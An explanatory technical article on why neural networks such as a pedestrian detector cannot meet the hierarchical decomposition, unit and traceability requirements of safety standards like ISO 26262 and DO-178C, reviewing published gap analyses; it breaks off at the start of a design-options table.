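# Neural networks and the hierarchical decomposition required by safety standards

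## What safety standards require when they ask for decomposition

Functional safety standards set out how engineers must develop electronic systems whose failure could injure people. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, aircraft manufacturers follow DO-178C and its companion ARP4754B, railway suppliers follow EN 50716, and makers of medical devices follow IEC 62304. IEC 61508 applies to industrial plant and was the model for ISO 26262. These standards share the method of hierarchical decomposition, in which engineers break a system into components, and those components into smaller ones, each with its own specified function and interface. The decomposition ends at the software unit, the smallest component that a standard expects engineers to specify, build and test on its own.

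A trained neural network has no software units. A network that finds pedestrians in camera images, for example, uses millions of numbers set by a training program, and no engineer wrote a specification for any of them. The decomposition that starts with the whole vehicle therefore stops at the network. An engineer who wants to use a network in a safety-related product has to find out which requirements this leaves unmet and what could substitute for them. An assessor has to decide whether the substitutes are good enough.

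### A braking system as the example

Take a car with a forward-facing camera and a neural network that searches each image for pedestrians. When the network reports one in the car's path, the car brakes without waiting for the driver. The failure that matters most here is a hazardous miss, an encounter in which the car needs to brake for a pedestrian and the network does not trigger the brakes in time. Suppose the manufacturer tolerates at most 1e-7 hazardous misses per driving hour (one in ten million hours), and that encounters which need braking occur at a rate of 1e-3 per hour (one in a thousand hours). The rate of misses equals the rate of encounters times the probability p of a miss in any one encounter, so:

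1e-3 × p ≤ 1e-7, and hence p ≤ 1e-4

The network may miss at most one encounter in ten thousand. This limit applies to the whole encounter, which spans many images, so the network can miss the pedestrian in some of them and the car can still brake in time. The calculation assumes that the camera, the wiring and the brakes never fail. Any part of the 1e-7 that the manufacturer reserves for their failures lowers the limit on the network.

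These figures are illustrative, and standards do not assign integrity levels by this calculation. An integrity level is the grade of rigour that a standard requires for a function. ISO 26262 uses the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers determine it by rating how severe the injuries could be, how much time the vehicle spends in situations where the hazard can arise, and how well a typical driver could prevent the harm. A braking aid in a car with an attentive driver may get a milder rating on that last point than the same function in a driverless car. Hazards below ASIL A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety measures.

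The level then determines what development work the standard calls for. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) counts 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262, each with a degree of recommendation for each ASIL. For handling errors in the architecture, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation at ASIL C and D, but independent parallel redundancy only at ASIL D. Similarly, in aviation, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A, the most critical, and 26 at level D.

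Salay and Czarnecki reduce all this to the principle that if a company develops software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The standards don't require anyone to measure an error rate, which is reasonable for programmed software because engineers have no trusted way of assigning a probability to a design mistake. IEC 61508 does attach bands of dangerous failures per hour to its levels, but for software it too prescribes techniques. A neural network, however, normally produces some wrong outputs even when its developers have done their work properly. That is why the braking example includes a number such as 1e-4, which is so small that testing alone can hardly confirm it.

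### Down one side of the V and up the other

Engineers draw the development process as a V. The left leg runs from the requirements on the whole product down to smaller parts, the code is at the bottom, and the right leg runs back up through tests of larger assemblies. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software assurance, describes rigorous checks at every transition between stages.

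The hazard analysis is at the top of the hierarchy. For the braking system, the team identifies a hazard (the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path) and derives from it the safety goal that the car shall brake in time whenever a pedestrian is in its path. A full analysis would also cover the opposite hazard, braking hard for no reason with a lorry close behind, and derive a second goal from it, because a network that braked all the time would satisfy the first.

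The next step is refinement, in which engineers turn a requirement at one level into more detailed requirements at the level below and check that nothing was lost. The functional requirements state what the vehicle's functions must do, for example that perception must report the pedestrian early enough and that the brakes must apply full force on request. The technical requirements name a camera, a processor and data links, set a deadline for each, and define what happens when the camera cannot see. The parts of these that fall to software become the software safety requirements. *AD-EYE* (2019), a paper on simulating safety concepts early in development, explains that engineers allocate the requirements at every stage to the architectural elements that exist at that level of detail. Engineers therefore add detail to the requirements and the architecture together, level by level.

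The software architects then split the software into components. One receives the images, another finds the pedestrians in them, a third tracks each pedestrian from image to image, and a fourth determines whether to brake. The architects split the fourth component further into units. One unit might compute the time to collision. Given a distance d and a closing speed v, it returns d/v if v is greater than zero, and otherwise reports that there is no collision course. A reviewer can read the code in a minute and can use the specification to identify edge cases to test, such as a speed of exactly zero or a negative distance.

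Testers then work upward, checking each unit against its own specification, then groups of units against the architecture, then the complete software on the car's processor against the software safety requirements. Finally, a car drives at a dummy on a test track, and the team compares the result with the safety goal. Testers also record structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the requirement-based tests exercise. Higher integrity levels require stricter coverage. At level C, DO-178C requires the tests to run every statement; at level B, to produce every possible outcome of each decision; and at level A, to show that each condition within a decision independently affects the result.

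Traceability connects the two legs of the V with recorded links that run from each hazard through the requirements to the implementation and its tests, and back. Someone who finds that the time-to-collision unit mishandles a speed of zero can follow the links up to the pedestrian hazard, or follow them down from the safety goal to a test result to check whether the goal has been met. The links support the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its intended use. Some teams also structure the safety case around the V. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) splits one claim about the whole vehicle into sub-claims that follow the phases of development, including requirements and verification.

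Engineers can refine three of the four software components in the example from architecture to unit without trouble. The fourth, which finds the pedestrians, is the neural network. Its requirement can be "report every pedestrian in the car's path", but an engineer cannot refine that into a lower-level requirement. Salay and Czarnecki, following earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, observe that the left leg of the V presupposes complete specifications, so that engineers can verify each refinement against the level above. If a level is missing, they have nothing to check the levels below it against.

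ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and ISO's summary of the software part (ISO, 2018) excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A network that misses a pedestrian in low sun while its hardware works correctly may not have malfunctioned in that sense. A related standard, ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality", covers such cases. But Salay and Czarnecki, who wrote while that standard was still a draft, found that it relied on hazard analysis and vehicle tests and set no software development requirements like those in ISO 26262. Engineers need both standards, and the requirement for units comes from ISO 26262.

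### Three meanings of one word

Engineers use "decomposition" to mean three operations, which are easy to confuse because one project may perform all of them in the same month.

Decomposing requirements is the refinement described above. For example, the requirement "brake in time" becomes separate deadlines for the camera, the software and the brakes.

Decomposition of the architecture is hierarchical decomposition in the strict sense, and it applies to the things that have to meet those deadlines. In ISO 26262's terms, a system contains components, and a component contains hardware parts and software units. The standard does not fix the number of levels. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) faults a diagram in ISO 26262 for giving every component at least one part or unit of its own, since a component in a deep hierarchy may consist entirely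 of subcomponents.

ASIL decomposition is the ISO 26262 rule that lets independent redundant elements share a safety requirement at lower integrity levels. For example, a carmaker can develop each of two headlights to ASIL A so that the pair meets ASIL B. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) treats the rule as a critical concept of the standard, and carmakers use it widely. But an engineer who applies it to the pedestrian detector gets two redundant detectors, and if both are neural networks, the rule doesn't divide either one into software units.

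Refinement and hierarchical decomposition are the two operations that a network interrupts, and standards outside the car industry demand them as well.

### The levels in five standards

Several of the editions are about to change. ISO reviewed and confirmed the 2018 edition of ISO 26262's software part in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the safety company UL did not expect the third edition before 2027, and expected it to tailor the software part to machine learning. IEC (2010) is the second edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. A third had reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, an entry in the catalogue of Albania's standards body. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the new edition will move the traceability requirements from the individual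 phases to a new table of activities that run through the entire software life cycle.

In medicine, the first edition of IEC 62304 (IEC, 2006) still applies, as amended in 2015. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the draft second edition would replace the standard's three safety classes with two levels. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) warns that manufacturers cannot yet claim conformity to that draft.

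| Standard and sector | Edition | Integrity levels | Levels of breakdown, from the top | Smallest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 Part 6, road vehicles | 2018 | ASIL A to D | Software safety requirements; software architecture; unit design and code | Software unit |
| IEC 61508-3, industrial plant and general use | 2010 | SIL 1 to 4 | Software safety requirements; software architecture; software system design; module design and code | Software module |
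| DO-178C with ARP4754B, civil aircraft | 2012 and 2023 | DAL E to A | Aircraft functions; systems; items; high-level software requirements; software architecture and low-level requirements; source code | Code that traces to a low-level requirement |
| EN 50716, railways | 2023 | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | Software requirements; architecture and design; component design; code | Software component |
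| IEC 62304, medical devices | 2006, amended 2015 | Class A to C | Software requirements; architecture of software items; units, with a detailed design for each in Class C | Software unit |

Integrity levels do not correspond exactly across the standards. ISO 26262 gives no official mapping from ASIL to the SIL of IEC 61508, and the worst accident behind an ASIL D rating involves a carload of people, while the worst behind DAL A involves a full airliner. The levels of decomposition are more similar, since all five standards put at least one layer of design between the software requirements and the code. The medical software standard relaxes its requirements the most at the lowest level. Its Class A, for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, is exempt from most of the design documentation, though a pedestrian detector would be unlikely to qualify for an equivalent exemption.

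Aviation authorities take the middle layers seriously. DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Very simple software may have a single level. Some applicants applied this exception to complex products, found late in their projects that they could not demonstrate compliance, and had to repeat work. Certification authorities responded in 2003 with a position paper, CAST-15, that advised against merging the two levels, and the 2012 edition of the standard added a note that an applicant may have to justify having only one. A developer who goes straight from "detect pedestrians" to a file of trained weights merges the levels even more completely than those applicants did. The obstacle for railway engineers is more direct, because EN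 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as not recommended at any safety integrity level.

The chain remains in newer documents written with AI in mind. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) looks at ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles), UL 4600 (autonomous products) and the EU AI Act, among others, and finds that all of them presuppose identified hazards, derived requirements, defined metrics and traceable evidence. This list is looser than the table above because it doesn't mention software units.

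### What the breakdown is for

ISO 26262 also describes what a good breakdown looks like. Its architectural principles, which the tool maker LDRA reproduces in their 2011 wording in *ISO 26262 a Pain in the ASIL?*, include "Hierarchical structure of software components" and "High cohesion within each software component". Cohesion means that everything inside a component serves the same purpose. The standard also restricts the size of components and their coupling, which is how much one component depends on the workings of another.

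The plainest reason standards require decomposition is that people have to read the design. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) write that decomposing a complex system into components makes it easier for human assessors to comprehend and lets engineers use formal analysis that works component by component. An assessor who cannot understand a whole braking system at once can study it one unit at a time, such as the unit that calculates time to collision.

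Small parts with clear interfaces also make faults easier to locate. If the test car hits the dummy and the log shows that the tracking component received a correct position but passed on a wrong one, the team has only a few pages of code to search and knows which tests to repeat after the repair. The supply chain depends on the same interfaces. *Correctness, confidence, and context* notes that different vendors rely on precise specifications at various stages of the V, so the firm that builds the brakes doesn't need to know how the camera software works.

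The most ambitious use of decomposition is to prove something about the whole system from facts about its parts. Let T be the longest time that may pass between a pedestrian stepping into a car's path and the brakes taking hold. If the camera, the detector, the braking decision and the brakes guarantee response times t1, t2, t3 and t4, and t1 + t2 + t3 + t4 ≤ T, then the car meets its deadline, and nobody has to test every combination of circumstances to show this. The argument works only if each component guarantees what the next one assumes. The detector, a neural network, can guarantee its response time because most designs perform the same amount of arithmetic for every image of a given size. But the braking decision also assumes that the detector reports every pedestrian in the path, which is harder to guarantee.

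### What a neural network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The camera image enters as a grid of brightness values. The first layer multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative results with zero. Such a layer turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights. Its output becomes the input of the next layer, through dozens of layers or more. The last layer outputs the answer, which for the braking system would be a set of boxes around pedestrians with a score for each.

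Training sets the network's weights. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and start the network with random weights. A number called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the marks. The training program uses calculus to find, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the step with another batch of images, many thousands of times. When the errors on images held back from training are low enough, the engineers freeze the model by storing the weights in a file, which the car uses unchanged.

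A frozen model does not learn on the road. It gives the same answer to the same image, apart from small differences between processors, so a test result stays valid as long as the model file and the hardware stay the same. Retraining produces a new model. Salay and colleagues point out that training on the same images can produce different weights, and that two such models may have very different structures even though they behave alike. This makes it hard to carry an old safety assessment over to a new version.

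Engineers call a network's layers and the connections between them its "architecture". Salay and colleagues regard this as closer to a generic execution layer, because training implements the function. The same layers would have learned to find traffic signs instead of pedestrians if they had been trained on different images and labels. A team can specify, review and trace the code that runs the layers like any other software, but the ability to recognise a pedestrian is in the weights.

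An engineer can inspect every one of those weights and follow it through each multiplication. People still call the network a black box because the engineer cannot learn from this what a weight is for. In the time-to-collision unit, d stands for a distance and v for a speed, and a reviewer who knows that can see whether d/v is right. Some learned models also have parts with known meanings. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a Bayesian network for weather prediction, whose nodes have names like "temperature" and "precipitation type". A pedestrian detector's weights have no names, and a single weight may help to recognise legs, prams and lamp posts at once, so reviewers cannot do a walkthrough of them.

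*Correctness, confidence, and context* reports an argument by Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of autonomous vehicles, that machine learning breaks the V model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. Taken literally, this is slightly inaccurate, since a frozen network is fixed arithmetic and no more random than the time-to-collision unit. The probability reflects the limits of what the engineer knows. She knows how often the network was right on a sample of images, but she has no specification of its parts from which to work out whether it will be right on the next one.

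## Finding the requirements a neural network cannot meet

Before looking for substitutes, the team behind the pedestrian detector has to know which requirements the detector cannot meet. Engineers find this out through a gap analysis, going through the standard clause by clause and recording whether the network can meet each one. Salay and Czarnecki did this for the whole software part of ISO 26262, using a procedure another team could copy. They restate each requirement, interpret it for a machine-learning component and judge how far it applies. Where it applies only in part, they suggest an amendment. They also look for risks, such as unmarked pedestrians in training images, that no clause covers because the standard's writers had programmed software in mind.

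The table applies the procedure to a few clauses, numbered as in the 2011 edition. The verdicts largely follow those of Salay and Czarnecki. A partial specification is a formal constraint that every input and output must satisfy but that does not fully determine the output, for example that no pedestrian is taller than 2.5 metres.

| Clause | Requirement | Verdict for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
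| 6.4.1 and 8.4.3 | Specify the safety-related behaviour, and the unit's internal design, in enough detail to implement them | Fails, because nobody can specify "pedestrian" completely |
| 7.4.14 | Detect errors at the level of the architecture | Range checks apply; plausibility checks need a partial specification |
| 8.4.4 | Follow design principles for source code, such as avoiding recursion | Applies to the code that runs the layers and has no meaning for the weights |
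| 8.4.5 | Verify the unit by walk-through, inspection and similar methods, and trace it to its requirements | Fails for the weights, because reviewers cannot read them |
| 9.4.3 | Test the unit | Interface and resource tests apply; requirement-based tests reach only as far as the partial specification |
| 9.4.5 | Measure structural coverage | Easy to meet, with little information gained about the weights |
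| 9.4.6 | Test in an environment close to the real one | Applies, and matters more than for programmed software |

A yes-or-no verdict on each clause would hide some important differences. A ban on recursion doesn't affect the team, because weights cannot contain recursion. The loss of inspection does matter. With structural coverage, the team can comply with the clause and still miss its purpose. For this reason, Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should define its techniques by intent. The rule against using a variable name twice, for example, exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. A team can write the intent of each clause next to its verdict even if the standard does not state it.

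### Four failures behind the gaps

Most of the gaps come from four properties of the detector. It has no complete specification, it contains no software units, retraining can rearrange whatever structure it has, and nobody can link a weight to a requirement. A workaround for one can leave the other three in place.

#### No complete specification to refine

The team would lack a complete specification even if programmers wrote the detector by hand. Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues (2012) made this argument in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, drawing on experience at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. They describe development as a series of system models, each of which maps inputs to outputs (f: I → O) in more detail than the one above. Engineers move from one system model to the next using what the paper calls a deductive model,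 which relates the inputs, outputs and functions of the upper level to those of the lower one. They can properly verify this step only if the mapping between levels is complete and gives a unique result.

Their example is an emergency brake with the safety goal that it must not activate unintentionally. To make the goal verifiable, engineers have to define "unintentionally", and they might write that the brake must not activate if the system has detected no obstacle. They then have to define an obstacle, perhaps as an object on a certain trajectory, and then define an object. For anti-lock brakes, such definitions end in physical models complete enough to show that the design is free of unsafe behaviour, but for driver assistance they end in assumptions about traffic and people, some of which will sometimes be false.

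A wrong assumption at one level passes to all the levels below. Spanfelner and colleagues describe an airbag, the subject of a court decision, whose designers had assumed that a certain acceleration meant an accident. The airbag could not distinguish an accident from other events that can produce the same acceleration, and a test against the specification would not have revealed the mistake.

The authors consider these weaknesses fundamental, however much sensors and computers improve. That is plausible for predicting what a pedestrian will do next, but it is less certain that it holds for every kind of perception. Salay and Czarnecki, for example, think engineers could precisely specify a requirement to detect any obstacle within 10 metres.

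A network can also have a specification and still be unreadable. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The algorithm computes the right answer, so it can serve as the network's specification. Engineers can compare the network with it, but they still can't read the network's weights as anything more than numbers.

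#### No software units

Salay and colleagues treat a unit as a distinct component that engineers can develop independently of the architecture. They argue that an end-to-end network, a single network trained to map raw sensor data directly to control commands or a driving path, has no unit level. In the braking example, only the detector is a network, so the tracking and braking components still have units.

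A team cannot specify, build or replace any part of the detector separately. If the detector is poor at recognising wheelchair users, the carmaker has to retrain the network, because it cannot have a supplier replace the responsible part. Retraining may change how the detector responds to everyone else.

#### Structure that retraining can change

Researchers might find a group of weights in the detector that responds to legs, then describe it, test it and treat it as a unit. Salay and colleagues object that such structure emerges from training, and that retraining on a slightly different set of images can change it arbitrarily. The structure described in the design document for the first release might then not exist in the second. The time-to-collision unit, by contrast, keeps its function until a programmer edits it. Experiments are needed to determine how much learned structure changes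 in practice.

#### No link from a weight to a requirement

Programmers write code to implement requirements, so they can record which lines belong to which requirement. Training sets a neural network's weights without producing such a record. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) consider it practically impossible to map the weights to specific functions afterwards, and conclude that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C. Traceability also helps reviewers guard against unwanted behaviour, because they can question any line of code that has no requirement behind it. They cannot use this check on a network, since no weight has a recorded link to a requirement.

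Some engineers trace requirements to the training data instead. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a "domain coverage model" that refines the high-level requirements into a description of the data, linking each requirement to a set of images. A reviewer, whose comments appear with the paper, objected that this gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. The objection is sound, because a team can prove that it trained the detector on 5,000 images of wheelchair users without showing that the detector recognises them. The same reviewer praised the paper's more modest proposal to keep every version of the network that training generates, along with the change in its score, although this history of the weights does not explain what they do.

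### How much of ISO 26262 survives

In 2017, Salay and colleagues published an early attempt to measure the gap. They counted 75 software techniques in ISO 26262, of which 34 apply to units and the rest to the architecture. They assumed that a network would only replace a unit, with programmed code around it. They then sorted the 34 unit techniques into those that apply directly to a network, those that need adapting and those that do not apply.

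About 40% of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) did not apply. Most of those that apply directly treat the unit as a closed box, such as testing with values at the edge of the permitted range. A few test its internals, such as fault injection, in which testers break connections or change weights at random to see how well the network still works. Among the techniques that the standard highly recommends, those that apply directly are mostly highly recommended at the lower ASILs, so they help less where the risk is greatest.

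The 40% is a rough guide to what a team loses. It includes rules about variable names, which a network doesn't need. On the other hand, the study classed the walk-through as a technique that needs adapting, and nobody can adapt it until reviewers have a way to understand the weights.

Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 report replaced the simple percentage with a weighted score. It covers verification methods, which check a design against its specification, and testing methods, and gives more weight to the methods that the standard recommends more strongly. For an integrity level a, the score is:

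S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all the methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the condition being studied, and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at level a, and 2 if it highly recommends it. The published figure is the average of S(a) over ASIL A to D.

This example uses three invented verification methods: reading the design with a colleague, reviewing a diagram of it, and calculating its running time. If reviewers cannot understand the implementation, only the running-time calculation still works. At ASIL A and B the standard recommends all three methods, so the score is 1 / (1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33. At ASIL C and D it highly recommends the reading and the calculation but only recommends the diagram review, so the score is 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.40. The average over the four levels is 0.37.

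With the real methods, Salay and Czarnecki obtained these scores:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between ASILs, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. Losing the specification rules out about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods. Losing interpretability rules out three quarters of the verification methods but almost none of the testing methods, because a tester only needs to know the right answer.

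Neither row describes the pedestrian detector, which lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable implementation. The 0.97 would apply to a network like the one that recommends cruising altitudes. The report gives no score for the combined case, but we can calculate limits from its figures if we assume that a method that works under each condition separately also works under both. For testing, the two conditions remove 0.48 and 0.03 of the total weight, so together they remove between 0.48 and 0.51, which leaves a score between 0.49 and 0.52. For verification, they remove 0.50 and 0.74 with an unknown overlap, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.26.

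These figures measure how much of the standard's list of methods remains usable. The authors judged whether each method works, and the weights of 1 and 2 are a convention. A team could lose a method with a small weight that was the only one able to catch a particular fault.

The 2017 paper counts 75 techniques and the 2018 report counts 83. Without its eight coding guidelines, on topics such as naming conventions and low complexity, the report's total is also 75. The unit rows in its table add up to 34, the same as in the earlier paper. The 40% and the 0.26 are still not comparable, because the 40% is an unweighted share of all unit techniques, including the design principles for code, while the 0.26 is weighted and covers only what remains of verification.

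Practitioners reached a similar view at about the same time. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held workshops with Swedish automotive experts in a project that included Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, they concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that its requirements for inspection and structural coverage would need special treatment. Workshops collect opinions, so this is weaker evidence than a count, but it suggests that people who build vehicles were familiar with the problem.

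Both Salay studies used the 2011 edition. The 2018 edition extended the standard from passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg to trucks, buses and motorcycles. It kept the software unit but moved inspection and unit testing into a single clause on unit verification, so some of the clause numbers above have changed. *What challenges does autonomous driving pose to ISO 26262 Part II?*, a 2017 trade article from Automotive IQ, noted that the new edition would not address autonomous driving as such. Exact figures for the 2018 edition would require repeating the counts, but neural networks still lack a specification and readable weights. The third edition might change more, since UL expects it to adapt the software part to machine learning.

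### Aircraft software without low-level requirements

SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, published the same document as ER-022. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The concerns it lists include specifications that consist of data, unintended behaviour that conventional tests are less likely to find, and the loss of explicit design descriptions.

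Dmitriev and colleagues point out that the document does not go through individual objectives. They did this for DO-178C, and the most interesting part of their analysis concerns low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from and which a trained network does not seem to have.

Dmitriev and colleagues solve this by having engineers train the network before software development begins and hand it, frozen, to the programmers as a finished design. The network consists of simple arithmetic, so the programmers can write code directly from it, which fits the definition of low-level requirements. The system requirements above it take the place of the high-level requirements. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, in which programmers work from an engineer's model in the same way.

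Treating the weights as low-level requirements meets the wording of the standard, but it changes what the later checks can find. DO-178C requires tests to show that the finished code complies with those requirements. With the weights as requirements, the tests show that the computer multiplies by the specified numbers. If training has produced weights that make a detector overlook people in wheelchairs, that error is part of the requirements, and code that complies with them will reproduce it.

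Reviewers should catch such an error one step earlier, when they check that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable to the high-level ones. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that people cannot do this for a network, but suggest that running the network on test data can support some of these objectives, much as DO-331 allows simulation to do for conventional models.

DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at DAL D, so the difficulty does not arise in the formal process there. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet every objective at that level. The altitude network from Collins is a DAL D function, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has agreed a method of compliance for it. However, DAL D is only for software whose failure would have minor effects, so a function that brakes for pedestrians would not qualify.

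The objectives for low-level requirements apply at DAL C and above. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) tries to meet them with a network that recognises airport signs. It treats the trained network as both the architecture and the low-level requirements, so it counts the objective to develop low-level requirements as satisfied. DO-178C also requires that low-level requirements conform to standards and trace to high-level requirements. The paper finds no counterpart to these two objectives in the machine-learning guidance of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and notes a possible gap. The classifier is "DAL C certifiable", as the paper's subtitle claims, only if an authority will accept a file of weights as a requirements document, despite the advice in CAST-15 against merging levels of requirements.

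### Full structural coverage from one photograph

The same paper leaves structural coverage out of its scope because the results would not be representative. A few lines of code show why. This Python function computes one layer of a network, max(0, Wx + b):

```
def layer(W, b, x):
    y = []
    for i in range(len(b)):
        s = b[i]
        for j in range(len(x)):
            s = s + W[i][j] * x[j]
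        y.append(max(0, s))
    return y
```

Suppose a tester runs the detector on one photograph of an empty car park. The run executes every line of code, which is the coverage DO-178C requires at level C. The only decisions in the code are whether to repeat each loop, and each decision goes both ways during the run, so the test also satisfies level B. No decision combines several conditions, so level A requires no further coverage. A programmer could write max(0, s) as an "if" statement, but one photograph would usually cover both branches, because the thousands of sums in a layer normally include both positive and negative values.

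If the test is run again with all the weights replaced by random numbers, coverage is still 100%, although the network can no longer recognise anything. The time-to-collision unit, by contrast, has one branch for a closing speed above zero and another for everything else. A tester who tried only positive speeds would see that one line never ran and would think to test a speed of zero.

Structural coverage is meant to reveal code that no requirement-based test has reached, which may mean that the code does something unintended or that a requirement is missing. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a single randomly chosen input covered all of a network's code, and Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that one test case is enough. This happens because the choices between behaviours are in the network's weights, which coverage tools treat as data, rather than in branches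 of the code as in ordinary software. Full code coverage of a network should therefore not reassure an assessor, although researchers have proposed other measures that count neurons instead of lines.

### Two misreadings of the problem

Randomness does not cause the four failures, although Zietsman (2026) writes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's requirements break down for AI systems because these systems are non-deterministic. A frozen detector is fixed arithmetic, and all four failures would remain even if engineers removed the small differences between processors. Tracking software often draws random numbers to represent where a pedestrian might be, yet it can have a specification, units and traceable code.

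Bezzecchi and colleagues are more accurate in describing a network's outputs as "neither random nor unpredictable". Their claim that it responds consistently to similar inputs is a little too strong, since small changes to an image can alter a network's answer. Zietsman identifies a real exception in language models, which, unlike a pedestrian detector, usually choose each word by a weighted random draw. The same question can therefore produce different answers, so a tester cannot confirm a result simply by repeating the test.

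The same paper also gives a better explanation, which is that the requirements do not specify the weights. It quotes a report on neural networks in aviation that describes the link between requirements and implementation as statistical. This holds even for a completely deterministic network. A team that treats randomness as the obstacle may spend months making the arithmetic repeatable. This will help its tests, but the assessor will still ask for the missing specification.

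People also sometimes misread IEC 61508 as banning neural networks. A table of architecture techniques in its software part lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. This entry refers to software that uses AI to respond to faults while the system is running, which a network that finds pedestrians does not do. Even where the entry applies, a developer may use the technique after justifying it to the assessor.

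The entry therefore does not rule out the detector, but the rest of IEC 61508 still requires a module design that the detector cannot provide. Railway engineers cannot use this argument because EN 50716 mentions machine learning explicitly.

### Calling the network one unit, or calling it data

An engineer might object that standards never set a minimum number of units, so the detector can be one large unit that takes an image as input and outputs a list of boxes. This view has some support. Dmitriev and colleagues treat a network as a single component and see no need to divide it architecturally, and Borg and colleagues start by assuming that a network will count as a software unit. The detector also has a clear interface and a single purpose, so from the outside it looks like a highly cohesive component.

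Labelling the detector a unit gives it a place in the architecture and means that someone must specify its behaviour and internal design, inspect it and trace it to the safety requirements. The detector does not meet these obligations, whatever its size. Salay and colleagues observe that without ISO 26262's limit on component size, an architecture could consist of one component. They add that it is hard to tell whether a network is too complex when nobody can see what it contains.

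Unit testing adds a further difficulty, because the standard requires unit tests to show that the unit achieves its specified functionality. Salay and Czarnecki infer that each failed test is serious at every ASIL, since programmers can always correct an error on a known input. The standard accepts a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. A network has an error rate like hardware, but the standard's software requirements apply to it. If the detector misses 3 pedestrians in a test set of 50,000, the team must account for three defects, even if the braking system as a whole stays below the illustrative limit of 1e-4 misses per encounter.

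Another objection is that the code that runs the layers is ordinary software, and the weights are only configuration data. Under DO-178C, a file that influences how software behaves without changing its executable code, such as a configuration table or database, is a parameter data item. A file of weights fits this description well.

But the standard allows this category only if developers verify all the code behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a table of a few dozen thresholds, each with a known meaning and range. If the file holds a network's weights, that behaviour is everything the network does, so the team still faces its original problem. Dmitriev and colleagues call such verification impossible for large networks and do not use the category.

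### Clauses that still apply unchanged

Salay and colleagues checked all ten parts of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 and found that machine learning affects two of them, those on hazard analysis and software. Much within these two parts stays the same. A network can have unusual faults, such as a bad training set, but they lead to a familiar failure, a wrong output for some input. Engineers can therefore analyse the effects of a failed neural-network detector as they would those of a programmed one.

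In the software part, range checks on inputs and outputs still work, as does monitoring whether the program executes its steps in the right order. Graceful degradation and error-correcting codes for data do not depend on how engineers built the component. Testers can check the detector's interface and measure its memory use and running time with the usual methods. The tracking component, the braking decision, the operating system and the code that runs the layers remain ordinary software, so the usual requirements apply to them.

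Dmitriev and colleagues find that an aviation project with a neural network can also meet the objectives for planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority at any assurance level. The plans must mention the problems with traceability and coverage, and configuration management must include the file of weights. The objectives for producing the executable code and loading it onto the aircraft's computer are the same as for any other software.

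The requirement to test in an environment close to the real one applies unchanged, but it deserves more attention than usual because a neural network can depend on the camera's position during development, which a programmed unit rarely does. If a detector learned from images taken at a particular height and angle, and the production car mounts its camera differently, results from the development images may not hold on the road.

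## Deciding how much of the system a network may implement

The tracking and braking components avoid the four failures because programmers write them. The team behind the braking system chose that division of work, and could have given the network more to do or less. It has four broad options:

| Design | What it would look like in the braking system | What engineers can still split into software units |
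|---|---|---|
| No network | Programmed code brakes for any obstacle that a radar or laser scanner measures | Everything |
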